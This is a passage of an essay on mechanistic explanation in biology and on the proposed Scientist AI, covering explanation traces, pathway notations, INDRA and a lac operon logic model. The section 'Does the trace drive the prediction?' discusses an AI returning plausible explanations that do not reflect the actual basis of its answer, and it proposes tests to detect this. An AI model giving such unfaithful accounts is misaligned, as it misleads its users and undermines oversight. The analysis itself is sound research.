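In 2011 Kaplan and Craver proposed a minimum standard for explanatory models. A model's variables must correspond to parts, activities or organisational features of the mechanism, and the dependencies between variables must correspond to causal relations between those things.

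One of the models they criticised describes people wagging both index fingers. If the fingers start out of step and the person speeds up, they suddenly switch to moving in step. Haken, Kelso and Bunz described this with an equation for the difference in phase *φ* between the fingers:

d*φ*/d*t* = −*a* sin *φ* − 2*b* sin 2*φ*.

The out-of-step pattern, *φ* = π, is stable only while *b*/*a* exceeds 1/4, and the ratio falls as the fingers speed up. The equation captures the switch very well, but *a* and *b* don't stand for anything in the nervous system, so Kaplan and Craver classed it as a description of the phenomenon.

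The standard applies to whatever a model includes, but doesn't determine how much the model should include. Kaplan also wrote in 2011 that adding relevant mechanistic detail improves an explanation, and critics took mechanists to believe that more detail is always better. In 2013 Levy and Bechtel objected that leaving out the details of the parts can clarify why a form of organisation has its effect.

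For example, in *E. coli*, the activator CRP switches on the gene for a second activator, AraC, and the genes for using the sugar arabinose need both. When the signal that activates CRP appears, those genes switch on only after AraC has built up, so a brief signal has little effect. When the signal stops, they switch off without a delay because they also need CRP. Other genes connected in this way can show the same delay in switching on but not off, so the shapes of CRP and AraC add little to an explanation of the delay.

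Batterman and Rice went further in *Minimal Model Explanations* (2014), arguing that a model can explain without accurately representing any particular system, as long as we know why the details it omits don't matter. One of their examples is R. A. Fisher's explanation of why so many species have about as many males as females. Suppose 20 males and 80 females produce 160 young. Each young animal has one father and one mother, so the males average eight young each and the females two. Parents of sons therefore get more grandchildren, which favours producing sons until the sexes are equally common. This explanation holds whether chromosomes or temperature determines an animal's sex.

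In Fisher's model, members of the rarer sex have more young on average, and this one causal relation must also hold in the real population. In some fig wasps, brothers compete to mate with their sisters, so extra sons are largely wasted and broods are mostly female. The example therefore seems compatible with Kaplan and Craver's standard, and shows how few variables a good explanation may need.

Craver and Kaplan replied to their critics in 2020 that only relevant details improve an explanation, and that relevance depends on the contrast someone wants explained. For example, the shape of AraC is relevant to why arabinose activates the protein and another sugar doesn't, but not to why the delay occurs when the genes switch on but not when they switch off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* report that Craver denies ever holding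 that more detail is better, and accepts that an ideally complete explanation would often be unwieldy.

This reply removes most of the disagreement about irrelevant detail, but it leaves open how much relevant detail an explanation should include. If every relevant detail improves an explanation, an account of the lac operon should include even the positions of the repressor's atoms, which biologists seldom mention.

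### Which parts to name and where to stop

Franklin-Hall, in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, argues that mechanists have no principle for choosing the kind of causal account or how much detail to give. Her example is explaining why a neuron releases neurotransmitter from one end when neurotransmitter reaches the other. In the textbook explanation, neurotransmitter opens channels in the membrane, sodium enters, and the electrical change opens more channels along the cell. At the far end, calcium enters and causes the release.

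Franklin-Hall then constructs three bad explanations of the same thing. One replaces the opening of the first channels with a slight vibration of the membrane that always accompanies it but has no effect on the release. Another divides the neuron into four equal chunks and describes each as changing the state of the next. The last describes every atom. All three have organised parts that change in regular ways, and all connect the input to the output correctly. She argues that the mechanists' own rules don't exclude them.

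The vibration is the easiest to exclude, using Woodward's test. If someone stopped the vibration without affecting the channels, the neuron would still release neurotransmitter. Franklin-Hall accepts that mechanists can borrow this account of causation, but points out that the exclusion then comes from Woodward's theory, not from theirs.

The four chunks are more difficult. Craver proposed that a part is a component of a mechanism if changing the part can change what the whole does, and if setting the whole in motion changes the part. A quarter of a neuron meets both conditions. Defining the right parts as the ones scientists accept only describes what scientists do, and it would not help us judge an AI system that proposed a part nobody had thought of.

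Deciding how deep an explanation should go raises a similar problem. Mechanists usually recommend explaining a mechanism by its immediate parts, and explaining those parts separately if anyone asks. Franklin-Hall asks why, if going down one level helps, it wouldn't help to keep going down to the atoms.

How much detail to give depends partly on what the explanation is for. Tetrodotoxin, the poison in pufferfish, blocks the sodium channels that carry the signal along many neurons. From the textbook account, a reader can work out that neurotransmitter will still bind at one end of a poisoned neuron but the signal won't travel. The four-chunk account doesn't allow this prediction because it leaves out sodium channels.

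The same consideration helps decide how much detail to include. Knowing what the lac repressor does is enough to predict the effect of destroying its gene, but predicting the effect of changing one of its amino acids requires knowing how that amino acid contributes to the repressor's shape or binding. Choosing parts this way depends on what the user wants to do, so it isn't the objective principle that Franklin-Hall was looking for. A user can still apply it when requesting an explanation, by listing the changes whose effects matter and asking for an account that includes whatever those changes act on.

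### How many parts can a reader follow?

Even after these choices, an explanation may have hundreds of parts. *Mechanistic Models and the Explanatory Limits of Machine Learning* (Ratti and López-Rubio, 2018) argues that models with that many parts can't explain anything to a human reader.

One example is PARADIGM, a program from 2010 that combines measurements from one cancer patient with published pathways to infer which pathways the disease has disrupted. It represents each gene, protein or complex as activated, normal or deactivated. To find an item's expected state, it counts the states of connected items as votes, keeping a state as it is across a positive link and reversing it across a negative one. It then estimates the states of items that nobody measured. The links have signs but contain no information about how one item affects another.

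Ratti and López-Rubio argue that biologists can explain with a model only if they can use it to work out how changing one part would affect the others, because that is how they plan the experiments that turn a possible mechanism into an established one. The psychologist Mary Hegarty found that people reading diagrams of mechanical systems infer the motion of one component at a time, and that earlier inferences fade from working memory as they add later ones. A model with too many components therefore can't be used this way. Since programs like PARADIGM perform better with more components, Ratti and López-Rubio conclude that making a model better at prediction makes it less useful for explanation.

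The claim about performance is the weakest part of the argument. Ratti and López-Rubio first say that a larger model "might yield better predictions", but later treat this as a fact without comparing the accuracy of models of different sizes. Adding variables can make predictions worse when there are few patients to learn from, because the program starts to fit noise. PARADIGM assembles interactions that biologists had already published rather than inferring new ones, so its size comes from pooling many small human explanations.

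The psychological claim is better supported, but Ratti and López-Rubio ask too much when they want a reader to be able to anticipate what one change would do at every other step. Most experiments require predicting only how one change affects one or two measurements, and a biologist can trace that through a large diagram with a pencil. Ratti and López-Rubio accept that computer simulations may help people understand larger models, though they think very large ones would still be too complex for anyone.

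In a follow-up, *Data science and molecular biology*, López-Rubio and Ratti (2019) looked for the same trade-off in the publications of The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large project that catalogued the molecular changes in tumours. They concluded that biologists have to choose between predicting and explaining. But the project's publications are fairly weak evidence about what readers can follow, because a project set up to make a catalogue would publish lists of genes whether or not its members could have explained more.

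Another way around the limit is to group the parts into modules. With 400 parts, 79,800 pairs might interact. If the parts fall into 20 modules of 20, there are 190 pairs within each module and 190 pairs of modules, for a total of 3,990, and a reader can study one module at a time. Biologists already do this when they treat the ribosome as a single thing that makes protein.

The calculation assumes that one simple link can summarise everything that passes between two modules. Herbert Simon called systems that roughly meet this condition "nearly decomposable". The lac operon is a fair example. Its activator regulates well over a hundred other genes, but a reader can usually treat the activator's level as an input and ignore those genes.

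Nesting works less well when feedback runs between modules, because no module's behaviour can then be worked out before the others'. Levy and Bechtel note that scientists can't trace a mechanism with multiple feedback loops in their heads and have to use simulations. This can happen with only a handful of parts, so the number of parts is a poor measure of how easy a mechanism is to follow.

Nesting also fails when an outcome depends slightly on a very large number of factors. In 2022 Yengo and colleagues linked about 12,000 genetic variants to human height, most with very small effects. A short account of why one person is taller than another might have to leave out most of the causes, and grouping them into modules would not change that. In such cases Ratti and López-Rubio may well be right that an accurate model has no readable mechanistic explanation. In other cases, it's reasonable to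 ask for modules with stated inputs and outputs, plus a list of the interactions between them.

### Do equations put biologists off?

Equations may be a poor substitute for long, hard-to-follow lists of parts, because they can also impede communication. The best-known evidence comes from *Heavy use of equations impedes communication among biologists* (Fawcett and Higginson, 2012). Fawcett and Higginson counted the equations set on separate lines in all 649 papers that three leading journals of ecology and evolution published in 1998, and the citations each paper had received by May 2011, excluding self-citations. Their analysis controlled for journal and paper length.

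Each additional equation per page of main text went with 28% fewer citations. The drop was 35% for citations from non-theoretical papers, and there was no clear change in citations from theoretical ones. The researchers classed a citing paper as theoretical if its title or abstract contained "model" or a related word, excluding some common empirical uses of those words. This rule correctly classified 84.5% of a sample of 200 papers. The results were similar among only the 247 papers with at least one equation, so the pattern isn't just a difference between papers with and without mathematics.

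Fawcett and Higginson also reported that equations in appendices made no difference to citations, and suggested moving some of the mathematics there. But their data don't rule out an effect as large as the one for the main text, since the 95% confidence interval for each additional appendix equation per page runs from 35% fewer citations to 52% more.

The study measured how often papers were cited, which doesn't show how well readers understood them. Papers full of equations may deal with narrower topics or be less useful to people doing fieldwork, and either could reduce citations even if every reader followed the mathematics. A biologist can also cite a paper without understanding it. Some later writers have missed this distinction; *Shedding light on the 'dark side' of phylogenetic comparative methods*, for example, cites the study as evidence that equations impede understanding. Testing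 that claim would require giving readers the same model with and without equations and comparing what they could predict from it.

Fawcett and Higginson's preferred remedy was to add more explanation between the equations, so that readers could judge whether the biological assumptions held in their own case. They warned that moving equations to an appendix could hide those assumptions, and advised stating them in the main text. The same advice would suit a scientist AI whose answer includes a formula, though citation counts can't show how much it would help.

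## What a scientist AI would have to produce

To state a formula's assumptions or group four hundred parts into modules, a system must have something to report besides its prediction. But developers usually train neural networks to answer questions directly, and what a network has learned is stored in billions of numbers that nobody can read.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed a Scientist AI with two separate components. A world model generates theories to explain the data, and an inference machine uses those theories to estimate how probable an answer is, given a question and its context. Their main motive was safety, because a system that only explains and predicts would have no goals to pursue against people's wishes. They also want it to help scientists, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026)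 names medicine as one field where it could suggest hypotheses.

### Theories and the probabilities they give

In this design, a theory is a set of statements, in ordinary or formal language, linked as causes and effects. Suppose a strain of *E. coli* makes beta-galactosidase even without lactose. One theory is that its repressor gene is broken. Another is that its operator is damaged, so a normal repressor can't bind to it.

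The world model weights each theory by its prior probability multiplied by the probability the theory gives to the data. The prior halves with each extra bit needed to write the theory down, so a theory 10 bits longer than another starts out 1,024 times less probable. If the longer theory makes each observation twice as probable as the shorter one does, the two have equal weight after ten observations.

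Now suppose someone gives the strain a working copy of the repressor gene on a separate piece of DNA. This should restore normal control if the original gene is broken, because the new repressor can bind the operator. It should make no difference if the operator is damaged. Say the two theories have weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and give restored control a probability of 0.95 and 0.05. The inference machine should answer

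0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77.

A system that used only the better theory would answer 0.95, which is overconfident.

A scientist AI would have to produce probabilities that statements are true, whereas a language model produces probabilities for the next word, which also depend on how people phrase things. The probabilities of statements can be multiplied to find how likely a whole pathway is. If a pathway has six steps, and each has a probability of 0.9 given the ones before it, the whole pathway has a probability of about 0.53.

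Nobody can list every possible theory, so in practice both components would be neural networks that approximate the ideal weights and averages. The search for theories can miss a good one. Bengio and colleagues compare it to looking for all the world's mountains with only an altimeter, and suggest giving the system every theory that scientists have proposed. That would stop it from overlooking known mechanisms, but it could still miss those that nobody has thought of.

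### Closer to a mechanism than to a formula

A formula could also predict the enzyme level, but it might have no terms for a repressor or an operator. The theories the world model generates can include statements about the parts and what they do, with links that show which statements depend on which.

These theories are readable only if they are sparse, meaning that each statement has few direct causes. Twenty components that can each be on or off have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 joint states, and a full table of their probabilities needs 1,048,575 numbers, since the last follows from the rest. If each component has two direct causes, it needs one probability for each of the four combinations of those causes, so 80 numbers suffice for all 20 components. A biologist can read 80 numbers and dispute them one at a time. With ten direct causes each, the components would need up to 20,480.

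This way of counting doesn't allow for loops such as the lac operon's permease feedback. A causal model can handle a loop by treating permease now and permease a minute later as separate components, with the same rule at every time step. Each component has its own rule, so the model also has the modularity Woodward wanted.

It still falls short of a mechanistic explanation in one respect, because it needn't name any activity. Bengio and colleagues use "causal mechanism" for the rule that links a statement to its direct causes. "Scarce glucose raises cyclic AMP" would be a valid link, even though it doesn't say how this happens. Adding that detail makes the theory longer, so the world model will rank the longer version higher only if the detail improves its predictions of the data. If the data never depend on the detail, a user who wants it will have to ask for it.

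Some of the rules could also be complicated formulas. A theory could even contain a whole trained predictor as a last resort, but that theory would be so long that any compact theory that fitted equally well would be given more weight.

### Reasons to expect legible theories

Bengio and colleagues expect the theories to be readable because the system would select theories that are short, predict well and take little computation to use. Human scientists have similar preferences, and they have produced concise causal accounts in words and mathematics. People can read these accounts, which predict a great deal when combined with tools such as simulators. Where scientists have no good theory and fit a neural network to the data instead, a graph of many small rules should still be easier to read than one large network.

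A short theory can still be unreadable, just as a compressed file is shorter than the original text but nobody can read it. Requiring theories to be written as statements helps more than requiring them to be short, but a short statement may still rely on an abstraction that no biologist has encountered. The length of a theory also depends on the language, since a concept with a short name shortens every theory that uses it. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice of language open.

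They also argue that describing how the world works takes much less information than answering questions about it. The rules of Go fit on a page of code, although playing it well takes a large neural network. The laws of physics are similarly short. Biology is harder to describe briefly because, as Smart said of radio sets, an explanation needs the wiring as well as the physics, and an organism has many parts and connections to describe. A preference for short theories won't shorten the list of 12,000 genetic variants linked to height.

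Their most interesting argument is that an AI with limited computing power can do better with less general theories. The equations of quantum physics are short and apply to everything in a cell, but no computer can use them to work out what a cell of roughly a hundred billion atoms will do. An AI that tried would have to approximate so crudely that the equations would seem to fit the data badly, and it would give them less weight. Chemical theories are less general and less exact, but the AI would have enough computing power to use them. For still larger systems, even chemistry takes too much computation, and concepts from biology, such as a repressor, work better.

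This partly answers Franklin-Hall's question about where an explanation should stop. It should stop at the level where the system has enough computing power to make predictions, though a reader may not be able to follow an explanation at that level. The preference for biological concepts should also weaken as computing power grows, but that may not matter for a long time, because predicting a cell from quantum physics is so far out of reach.

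### The Predictor, the Explainer and the explanation trace

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) gives a more formal version of the design. Its central component, the Predictor, takes a question with its context and returns a probability. The Predictor can answer directly, which is quick but less reliable on unfamiliar questions, or use a second component called the Explainer.

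The Explainer proposes latent statements, which are about unobserved things that may bear on the answer. The Predictor estimates how probable these statements are, samples whether each is true, and averages the resulting answers. The system can then return the statements with the averaged answer, as an explanation trace. A separate layer of software can withhold the answer if the risk of harm looks too high.

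For the mutant strain, the Explainer might propose "the repressor gene is broken". The Predictor would give this statement a probability of 0.8, then answer 0.95 when it samples the statement as true and 0.05 when false, which again averages 0.77. A reader needs to see both conditional answers as well as the statement, because otherwise the trace shows what the system considered but not how much it affected the prediction.

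The Explainer can also arrange its statements in a chain or graph, but the design doesn't require it. A trace could therefore be a plain list of statements, so anyone who wants a mechanism should also ask for the links between them.

### Separating claims from facts

Most of what a machine can learn about biology comes from what people have written, and some of that is wrong. A language model trained to continue text learns what biologists tend to write, whether or not it is true. The 2026 design is meant to avoid this by separating "someone claimed X" from "X".

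Before training, a step called contextualization would label every record as either a factual observation or a communication act. Factual observations are direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements. Most other records would be communication acts that include a source and date, such as "In 2019 this group reported that protein P activates gene G". That record is true even if the group was wrong. The Explainer must then propose "P activates G" as a separate statement, and the Predictor estimates its probability.

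Bengio and colleagues expect the Predictor to learn about facts this way because one fact can account for many records. If P activates G, that explains why several laboratories reported it and why their measurements agree. Otherwise, each report needs its own explanation. A user should then be able to ask whether P activates G and get an estimate of how likely that is, rather than a prediction of what a review article would say.

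The line between factual records and claims is hard to draw in biology. A dark band on a gel is a measurement, but "the protein binds this DNA" is an inference from it. The paper gives "The Earth orbits the Sun" as an example of a verified fact, although nobody measured it directly, yet it treats scientific theories that people communicate as claims. The system takes factual records as certain, so if the designers entered a widely accepted but mistaken mechanism as a fact, later evidence could not lower its probability. Bengio and colleagues accept that labelling errors will sometimes occur, and recommend checks on data quality.

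They also raise the objection that nearly all the training data outside mathematics and formal science would be claims, so the system might not learn to handle statements of fact in other subjects. They reply that the Explainer makes the Predictor estimate the truth of every claim it processes, and that scientific measurements would give the system some direct practice with statements of fact. They acknowledge that whether this is enough is an empirical question.

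### What exists so far

The theorems in the 2026 paper cover safety and calibration, not whether anyone can read the theories. The main one limits the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount even after the software layer has withheld the answers it judges risky. The limit is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group of untrained ones with similar training error, multiplied by the most that training can increase that share. If the share were one in a billion and training could increase it a thousandfold, the limit would be one in a million. In practice nobody can calculate either number directly, and the argument that they are small is informal.

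The Predictor will also seldom be confident where an ideal Bayesian reasoner with the same data would not be, assuming its answers get ever closer to that reasoner's as training continues. The ideal reasoner's answers can still be wrong if the data are poor.

An explanation also depends on the system understanding its statements as a reader would. Bengio and colleagues assume that it will, given enough data and computing power. They suggest testing this by paraphrasing, translating or contradicting statements and checking whether the system's probabilities change as they should.

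Much less exists as working software. As of the 2025 paper, researchers had tried the methods for generating causal theories only on short theories in particular domains, with networks much smaller than the leading AI systems use. The 2026 paper describes what contextualization must do but gives no finished algorithm and leaves empirical validation to future work.

In July LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources, which it will use to train and evaluate core components at scale. In September LawZero (2026) announced up to C$300 million in funding from Canada and Germany. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a promotional essay from November 2026, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. The system will first monitor other AI systems, so biologists may have to wait longer for one that explains mechanisms.

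### Does the trace drive the prediction?

Bengio and colleagues conceded in 2025 that even a finished system would often give answers that nobody could fully interpret. People seldom know all the causes of what they ask about. If a biologist has measured three of 20 on-off components, an exact answer may require adding up the 131,072 possible states of the other 17. A neural network instead learns a shortcut that isn't written down anywhere. Physicists similarly may know the equations for flowing water but judge by intuition how it will move. The proposed remedy is to let users ask for more detail about any part of an explanation.

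A more detailed explanation does not help if the prediction is based on something else. The system might recognise the mutant strain's name from a published paper, base its answer on that, and still return a sensible statement about the repressor gene. This could easily happen if it answered directly and produced the trace separately. When the Predictor averages over the Explainer's statements, the statements enter the calculation but may hardly affect the result.

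Bengio and colleagues reply that training discourages empty explanations, because statements have to improve the predictions and training penalises the inconsistent probabilities that result when reasons don't support a conclusion. This is a fair reason to expect traces to be informative in general, but it doesn't show that any particular trace is. A trace can also be consistent and still leave out the factor that matters most. Bengio and colleagues admit that the network may contain beliefs it can't put into statements.

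A user could test a trace by altering something and checking whether the prediction changes. In the example, the system gives a probability of 0.77 that a working repressor gene will restore control.

| Change | Answer if the trace is the real basis |
|---|---|
| Tell the system that the strain's own repressor gene is broken | Rises to 0.95 |
| Tell it that the gene is intact | Falls to 0.05 |
| Tell it that *lacA*, which is irrelevant here, is broken | Stays at 0.77 |
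| Give the strain a different name | Stays at 0.77 |

If the answer changes with the strain's name while the trace stays the same, something outside the trace is affecting it.

Removing a statement is harder to interpret. A consistent Predictor would still account for the possibility of a broken gene, so its answer should stay at 0.77 without the statement in the trace. The Explainer might also generate the same idea again in other words. Removal is more useful if the system had treated the statement as true. Withdrawing "the repressor gene is broken" should then lower the answer from 0.95 to 0.77.

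A trace can pass all these tests and still be wrong about the biology, because the tests show only what the system's prediction depends on. They also don't distinguish causes from signs, such as a falling barometer before a storm. To find out whether the system treats something as a cause, the user has to ask it what would happen if someone intervened on that thing.

### Who chooses and runs the experiments

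A system without goals won't run experiments on its own initiative, so in the 2025 proposal it suggests them and people carry them out. It would tend to suggest the experiments it predicts will most reduce its uncertainty about the theories, and a second copy of the system would screen out dangerous or unethical ones.

Adding a working repressor gene to the mutant strain would be a good experiment. If control returns, the weight of the broken-gene theory rises from 0.8 to about 0.99. If it doesn't, the weight falls to about 0.17. Measuring the enzyme again without lactose wouldn't help distinguish the theories, because both predict the same result. The most informative experiment won't always be the one to run, since scientists also have to consider cost, time and available equipment.

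Some questions can't be settled without an intervention. Suppose components A and B are usually on together in undisturbed cells. The theories "A causes B" and "B causes A" each need three probabilities and can fit the data equally well, so neither the data nor a preference for shorter theories can distinguish them. Switching A on or off and checking whether B changes could show which is right.

In the 2026 version, the results of acting on a prediction can't influence the training run that produced it, because that could reward the system for affecting the world. A user can mention a new result in the next question, but the Predictor itself learns from it only if the developers add it to a later dataset and train again. Someone could connect the Predictor to software that orders experiments automatically, but the combined system might be an agent, and the paper's safety theorem doesn't cover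 agents built on the Predictor.

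## Writing a mechanism down so that predictions follow from it

An explanation trace might contain the statement "lactose activates the lac operon". Few biologists would object, but lactose acts only indirectly, through allolactose and the repressor. "Activates" is also consistent with several false accounts, such as lactose binding the activator. The statement has to specify what kind of relation it describes before anyone can use it to work out what a mutation would do.

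### What an arrow can mean

Informal diagrams have the same problem. In a typical drawing of the lac operon, one arrow stands for the conversion of lactose to allolactose, another for the transport of lactose through the permease, and a third for the activator's effect on transcription. A reader who already knows the biology can tell these arrows apart, but others may confuse them and make wrong predictions.

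Suppose a diagram shows A→B and someone removes A. If the arrow means that A turns into B, the cell should run out of B unless it has another source. If it means that A carries B into the cell, B should build up outside. If it means that A binds B, the amount of B may not change at all. If the arrow only records a correlation, we can't predict from the diagram what will happen to B.

*Automated assembly of molecular mechanisms at scale from text mining and curated databases* (Bachman, Gyori and Sorger, 2023) describes an error made by a program that reads papers. The program concluded from ten publications that the enzymes MAOA and MAOB bind each other, but the "association" reported in all ten was statistical.

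Databases that experts compile by hand can also disagree. Pathway Commons, which combines many of them, has at least eight versions of a single reaction, in which the protein MEK1 phosphorylates (attaches phosphate to) the protein ERK2. In some versions MEK1 attaches phosphate at one site and in others at two, and only one version explicitly requires MEK1 to be active.

According to *From word models to executable models of signaling networks using automated assembly* (Gyori, Bachman and colleagues, 2017), ordinary language has the advantage that a writer can report an incomplete finding without inventing the missing part, whereas someone using a notation that requires every detail has to guess. The paper's rule for a good notation is "don't know, don't write".

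### Formal notations and pathway databases

The Systems Biology Graphical Notation (SBGN) has three languages for drawing diagrams with a fixed set of symbols. Process Description shows molecules and the processes that consume or produce them. The free repressor, the repressor on the operator and the repressor with allolactose attached are three separate items, with a process for each change between them. Activity Flow shows only influences, so the same part of the diagram becomes allolactose inhibiting the repressor and the repressor inhibiting transcription. *Translation of SBGN maps* describes these maps as "often ambiguous". The symbol for inhibition is the same whether one protein blocks another, destroys it or keeps it somewhere else.

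Process Description is more precise but can become unmanageable. A protein with ten sites that can each carry a phosphate has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible forms, with 10 × 2⁹ = 5,120 ways to add a single phosphate. *Promoting Coordinated Development of Community-Based Information Standards for Modeling in Biology* recommends SBGN's remaining language, Entity Relationship, for such cases. That language describes each relationship independently of the others and leaves out the order of events.

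Rule-based languages such as Kappa solve the same problem in a form that a computer can simulate. A Kappa rule includes only the features that matter to one step. If an enzyme can add phosphate to each of the ten sites regardless of the other nine, ten rules replace the 5,120 steps. But the simulation needs a rate for every rule, and readers can't tell from the rules alone which sequences of events they allow.

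A statement in Biological Expression Language (BEL) is closer to a sentence. It has a subject, a relation and an object, for example "the activity of protein A directly increases the amount of protein B". BEL's vocabulary distinguishes causes from correlations, and direct effects from those that may have steps in between. The writer can attach the source, species and cell type to each statement. Language models can now write some BEL statements, and *textToKnowledgeGraph* describes a tool that turns a published paper into a network of them.

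The Gene Ontology, a shared vocabulary for what genes do, has its own format, the Causal Activity Model or GO-CAM. Its basic unit is an activity of a gene's product, along with where the activity happens and which larger process it belongs to. Causal links connect these activities. *The Gene Ontology resource* shows part of a model of how a worm's intestine responds to bacteria, in which a phosphate-removing activity negatively regulates a kinase in the cytosol. Such a model comes close to describing the entities, activities and organisation that Machamer and colleagues required of a mechanism. Computers can check it for consistency, but *The status of causality in biological databases* calls the format "cumbersome at best" for people to understand, so curators use a graphical editor.

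*The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026* (Aleksander, Balhoff and colleagues, 2025) reports 1,571 expert-made GO-CAMs as of July 2025, 907 of them for humans. It also reports that when the fission yeast database PomBase joined its models into one, some pathways appeared to be a single essential chain, yet contained genes that the yeast can live without. Every gene in an essential chain with no alternative route should be essential, so either the yeast has another route or part of the model is wrong. A vaguer description might not have exposed the conflict.

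Reactome is a database of human biology that follows SBGN's Process Description in most respects. Each reaction has inputs and outputs, and may have a catalyst and regulators. Reactions connect when an output of one is an input, catalyst or regulator of another. In June 2026, Reactome contained 16,423 reactions involving 11,694 human proteins (Li, Milacic and colleagues, 2026, *Eight quick tips for using the reactome knowledgebase*).

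When biologists know that a change happens but not how, Reactome's curators enter it as a "black box" event. For example, biologists may know that an enzyme activates a protein by cutting it, but not which enzyme. A scientist AI could do the same, which would help readers see where its explanations have gaps.

Reactome also links its reactions to published evidence, which makes errors easier to trace. In *The Reactome Knowledgebase 2026*, Ragueneau, Gong and colleagues (2025) found 62 retracted papers among Reactome's sources. They reviewed the 90 affected reactions, revised 66 and removed 18.

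KEGG covers many species, using groups of corresponding genes to transfer its pathway maps from one to another. Biologists often use such databases to find pathways that contain more of the genes that changed in an experiment than expected by chance. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *BIOME-Bench* that the resulting scores leave out the molecules' states, the direction of the intervention and the causal steps in between. A high score therefore doesn't indicate whether a drug turned the pathway up or down.

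| Notation or database | Basic unit | What a user still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| SBGN Process Description | A process that turns some molecules into others | How fast each process runs |
| SBGN Activity Flow | The influence of one activity on another | What physically happens at each step |
| BEL | A finding, with its source | How several causes of one thing combine |
| GO-CAM | What a gene product does, and where | How several causes of one thing combine |
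| Reactome | A human reaction, with its regulators | Which reactions a particular cell is using |
| KEGG | A pathway map for many species | Which parts of the map a particular cell is using |
| Kappa | A rule for one kind of step | How fast each rule operates |

### From papers to running models

Writing out mechanisms by hand is slow. From 2014 to 2019 the US defence research agency DARPA ran a programme called Big Mechanism, which aimed to have computers read scientific papers, assemble mechanisms from them and model those mechanisms. The Gyori Lab, now at Northeastern University, built a system for the programme called INDRA, the Integrated Network and Dynamical Reasoning Assembler.

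Gyori and colleagues give the example sentence "MEK1 phosphorylates ERK2 at threonine 185 and tyrosine 187". A language-processing program identifies the two proteins and links them to database entries. INDRA then produces two statements, one for each site. Each statement has a type, here phosphorylation, and fields for the enzyme, its target and the site.

These statements don't contain enough detail for a simulation. INDRA adds the missing detail according to a policy the user chooses. Under the "two-step" policy, for example, the enzyme first binds its target, then modifies and releases it. The result is a set of differential equations that a computer can solve. INDRA keeps the statements separate from the added assumptions, so a user who gets an odd result can check whether it comes from the published biology or from a detail the software filled in.

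From a few simple English sentences about p53, a protein that responds to DNA damage, INDRA built a model whose qualitative behaviour matched that of an existing model made by hand.

People had written those sentences for the purpose, and published papers are much harder for programs to read. Bachman and colleagues ran six reading programs on 567,507 articles about human genes and added the contents of several databases. This produced about 6.7 million raw statements. After filtering them, correcting names and merging duplicates, INDRA had about 900,000 distinct statements, 63% of them supported by only a single sentence or database entry.

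Two of the researchers then checked a sample of 1,800 statements against the source sentences. The table gives the number correct out of the number checked, for statements a program had found once and for those it had found ten times.

| Reading program | Found once | Found ten times |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | 57 of 119 | 20 of 24 |
| Sparser | 9 of 25 | 11 of 12 |
| MedScan | 63 of 96 | 13 of 19 |
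| TRIPS | 158 of 199 | 9 of 9 |
| RLIMS-P (phosphorylation only) | 87 of 109 | 25 of 25 |

About 73% of the sampled statements were correct. The figure for the full collection is probably lower, because the researchers oversampled statements with many mentions. Statements that only one program had found made up 81% of the collection but only 35% of the sample. A statement counted as correct if the text supported it, so a correct statement could still repeat an error in the paper.

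Typical errors include reversing an effect, so that inhibition becomes activation, and missing a "not". One sentence reported that attempts had *not* identified phosphorylation of one protein by another, and three programs treated it as evidence that the phosphorylation occurs.

INDRA estimates how far to trust a statement by separating two kinds of error. A random error affects one sentence and is unlikely to recur, while a systematic error affects every sentence of a certain kind. If *e*ₛ is the systematic error rate, *e*ᵣ is the random one and a program has found the statement *k* times, the probability that it is wrong is

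*e*ₛ + (1 − *e*ₛ) *e*ᵣᵏ.

With illustrative rates of *e*ₛ = 0.15 and *e*ᵣ = 0.4, this gives 0.49 for one mention, 0.29 for two and 0.15 for ten. Further mentions hardly help, because a program that misreads "association" as binding will do so every time. A second program that makes different mistakes helps more. For statements that only Reach had found, accuracy improved from one mention to two but not much after that.

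INDRA is still in use. The group maintains a searchable database of its statements, models that are updated automatically as new papers appear, and a tool that draws a pathway map from an English description and exports it to formats including SBGN and Kappa. The group has also begun using a language model to check what the older programs extracted. The model is meant to catch errors such as reading "the kinase-dead RSK1 mutant, however, was unable to phosphorylate YB-1" as a report of phosphorylation. According to Gyori Lab's *indra-belief-model* page, it judged about 84% of 501 extractions correctly, so anyone relying on a particular statement should still read the sentence behind it.

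### Running the lac operon

A small mechanism can be turned into a running model without any software. Consider the sentence "Without allolactose, the repressor sits on the operator and blocks transcription." Splitting it into separate claims, and doing the same for the rest of the standard account, gives these typed statements:

| Subject | Relation | Object |
|---|---|---|
| Repressor | binds | operator |
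| Repressor on the operator | decreases | transcription of the lac genes |
| Allolactose | decreases | binding of the repressor to the operator |
| Activator | increases | transcription of the lac genes |
| Glucose | decreases | activity of the activator |
| Permease | transports | lactose into the cell |
| Beta-galactosidase | converts | lactose to allolactose |

The statements still don't determine what the cell will do, because they leave out how the activator and repressor combine. If transcription needs both an active activator and a free operator, the genes are on only when lactose is present and glucose is absent. If either is enough, the genes are also on when both sugars are present and when neither is. Both versions fit the same arrows, so the modeller has to choose between them using other evidence, and the standard account supports the first.

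With that choice made, four logical rules describe the operon:

- The activator is on if glucose is absent.
- The repressor is on if the inducer is absent.
- Expression is on if the activator is on and the repressor is off.
- The inducer is present if lactose is present and expression is on.

"Expression" here means a high level of transcription, and stands for both the permease and the enzyme. The inducer is allolactose. The rules leave out the fact that glucose blocks the permease, but including it wouldn't change when expression is on.

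Suppose a cell has been growing on glucose, so that the activator, inducer and expression are off and the repressor is on. Someone then replaces the glucose with lactose. At each step, every rule uses the values from the step before. The activator comes on, but the repressor stays on because there is no inducer. There is no inducer because expression is off, and expression is off because the repressor is on. The operon therefore never switches on, however long the model runs.

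Real cells do switch on, so something is missing. If the model starts with expression on, the activator on, the inducer present and the repressor off, it stays on. The problem is therefore how the process begins. The rules had left out basal expression, the few molecules of permease and enzyme that a cell makes even without lactose. It's easy to overlook in a written account, where each step sounds reasonable by itself. The corrected rule is:

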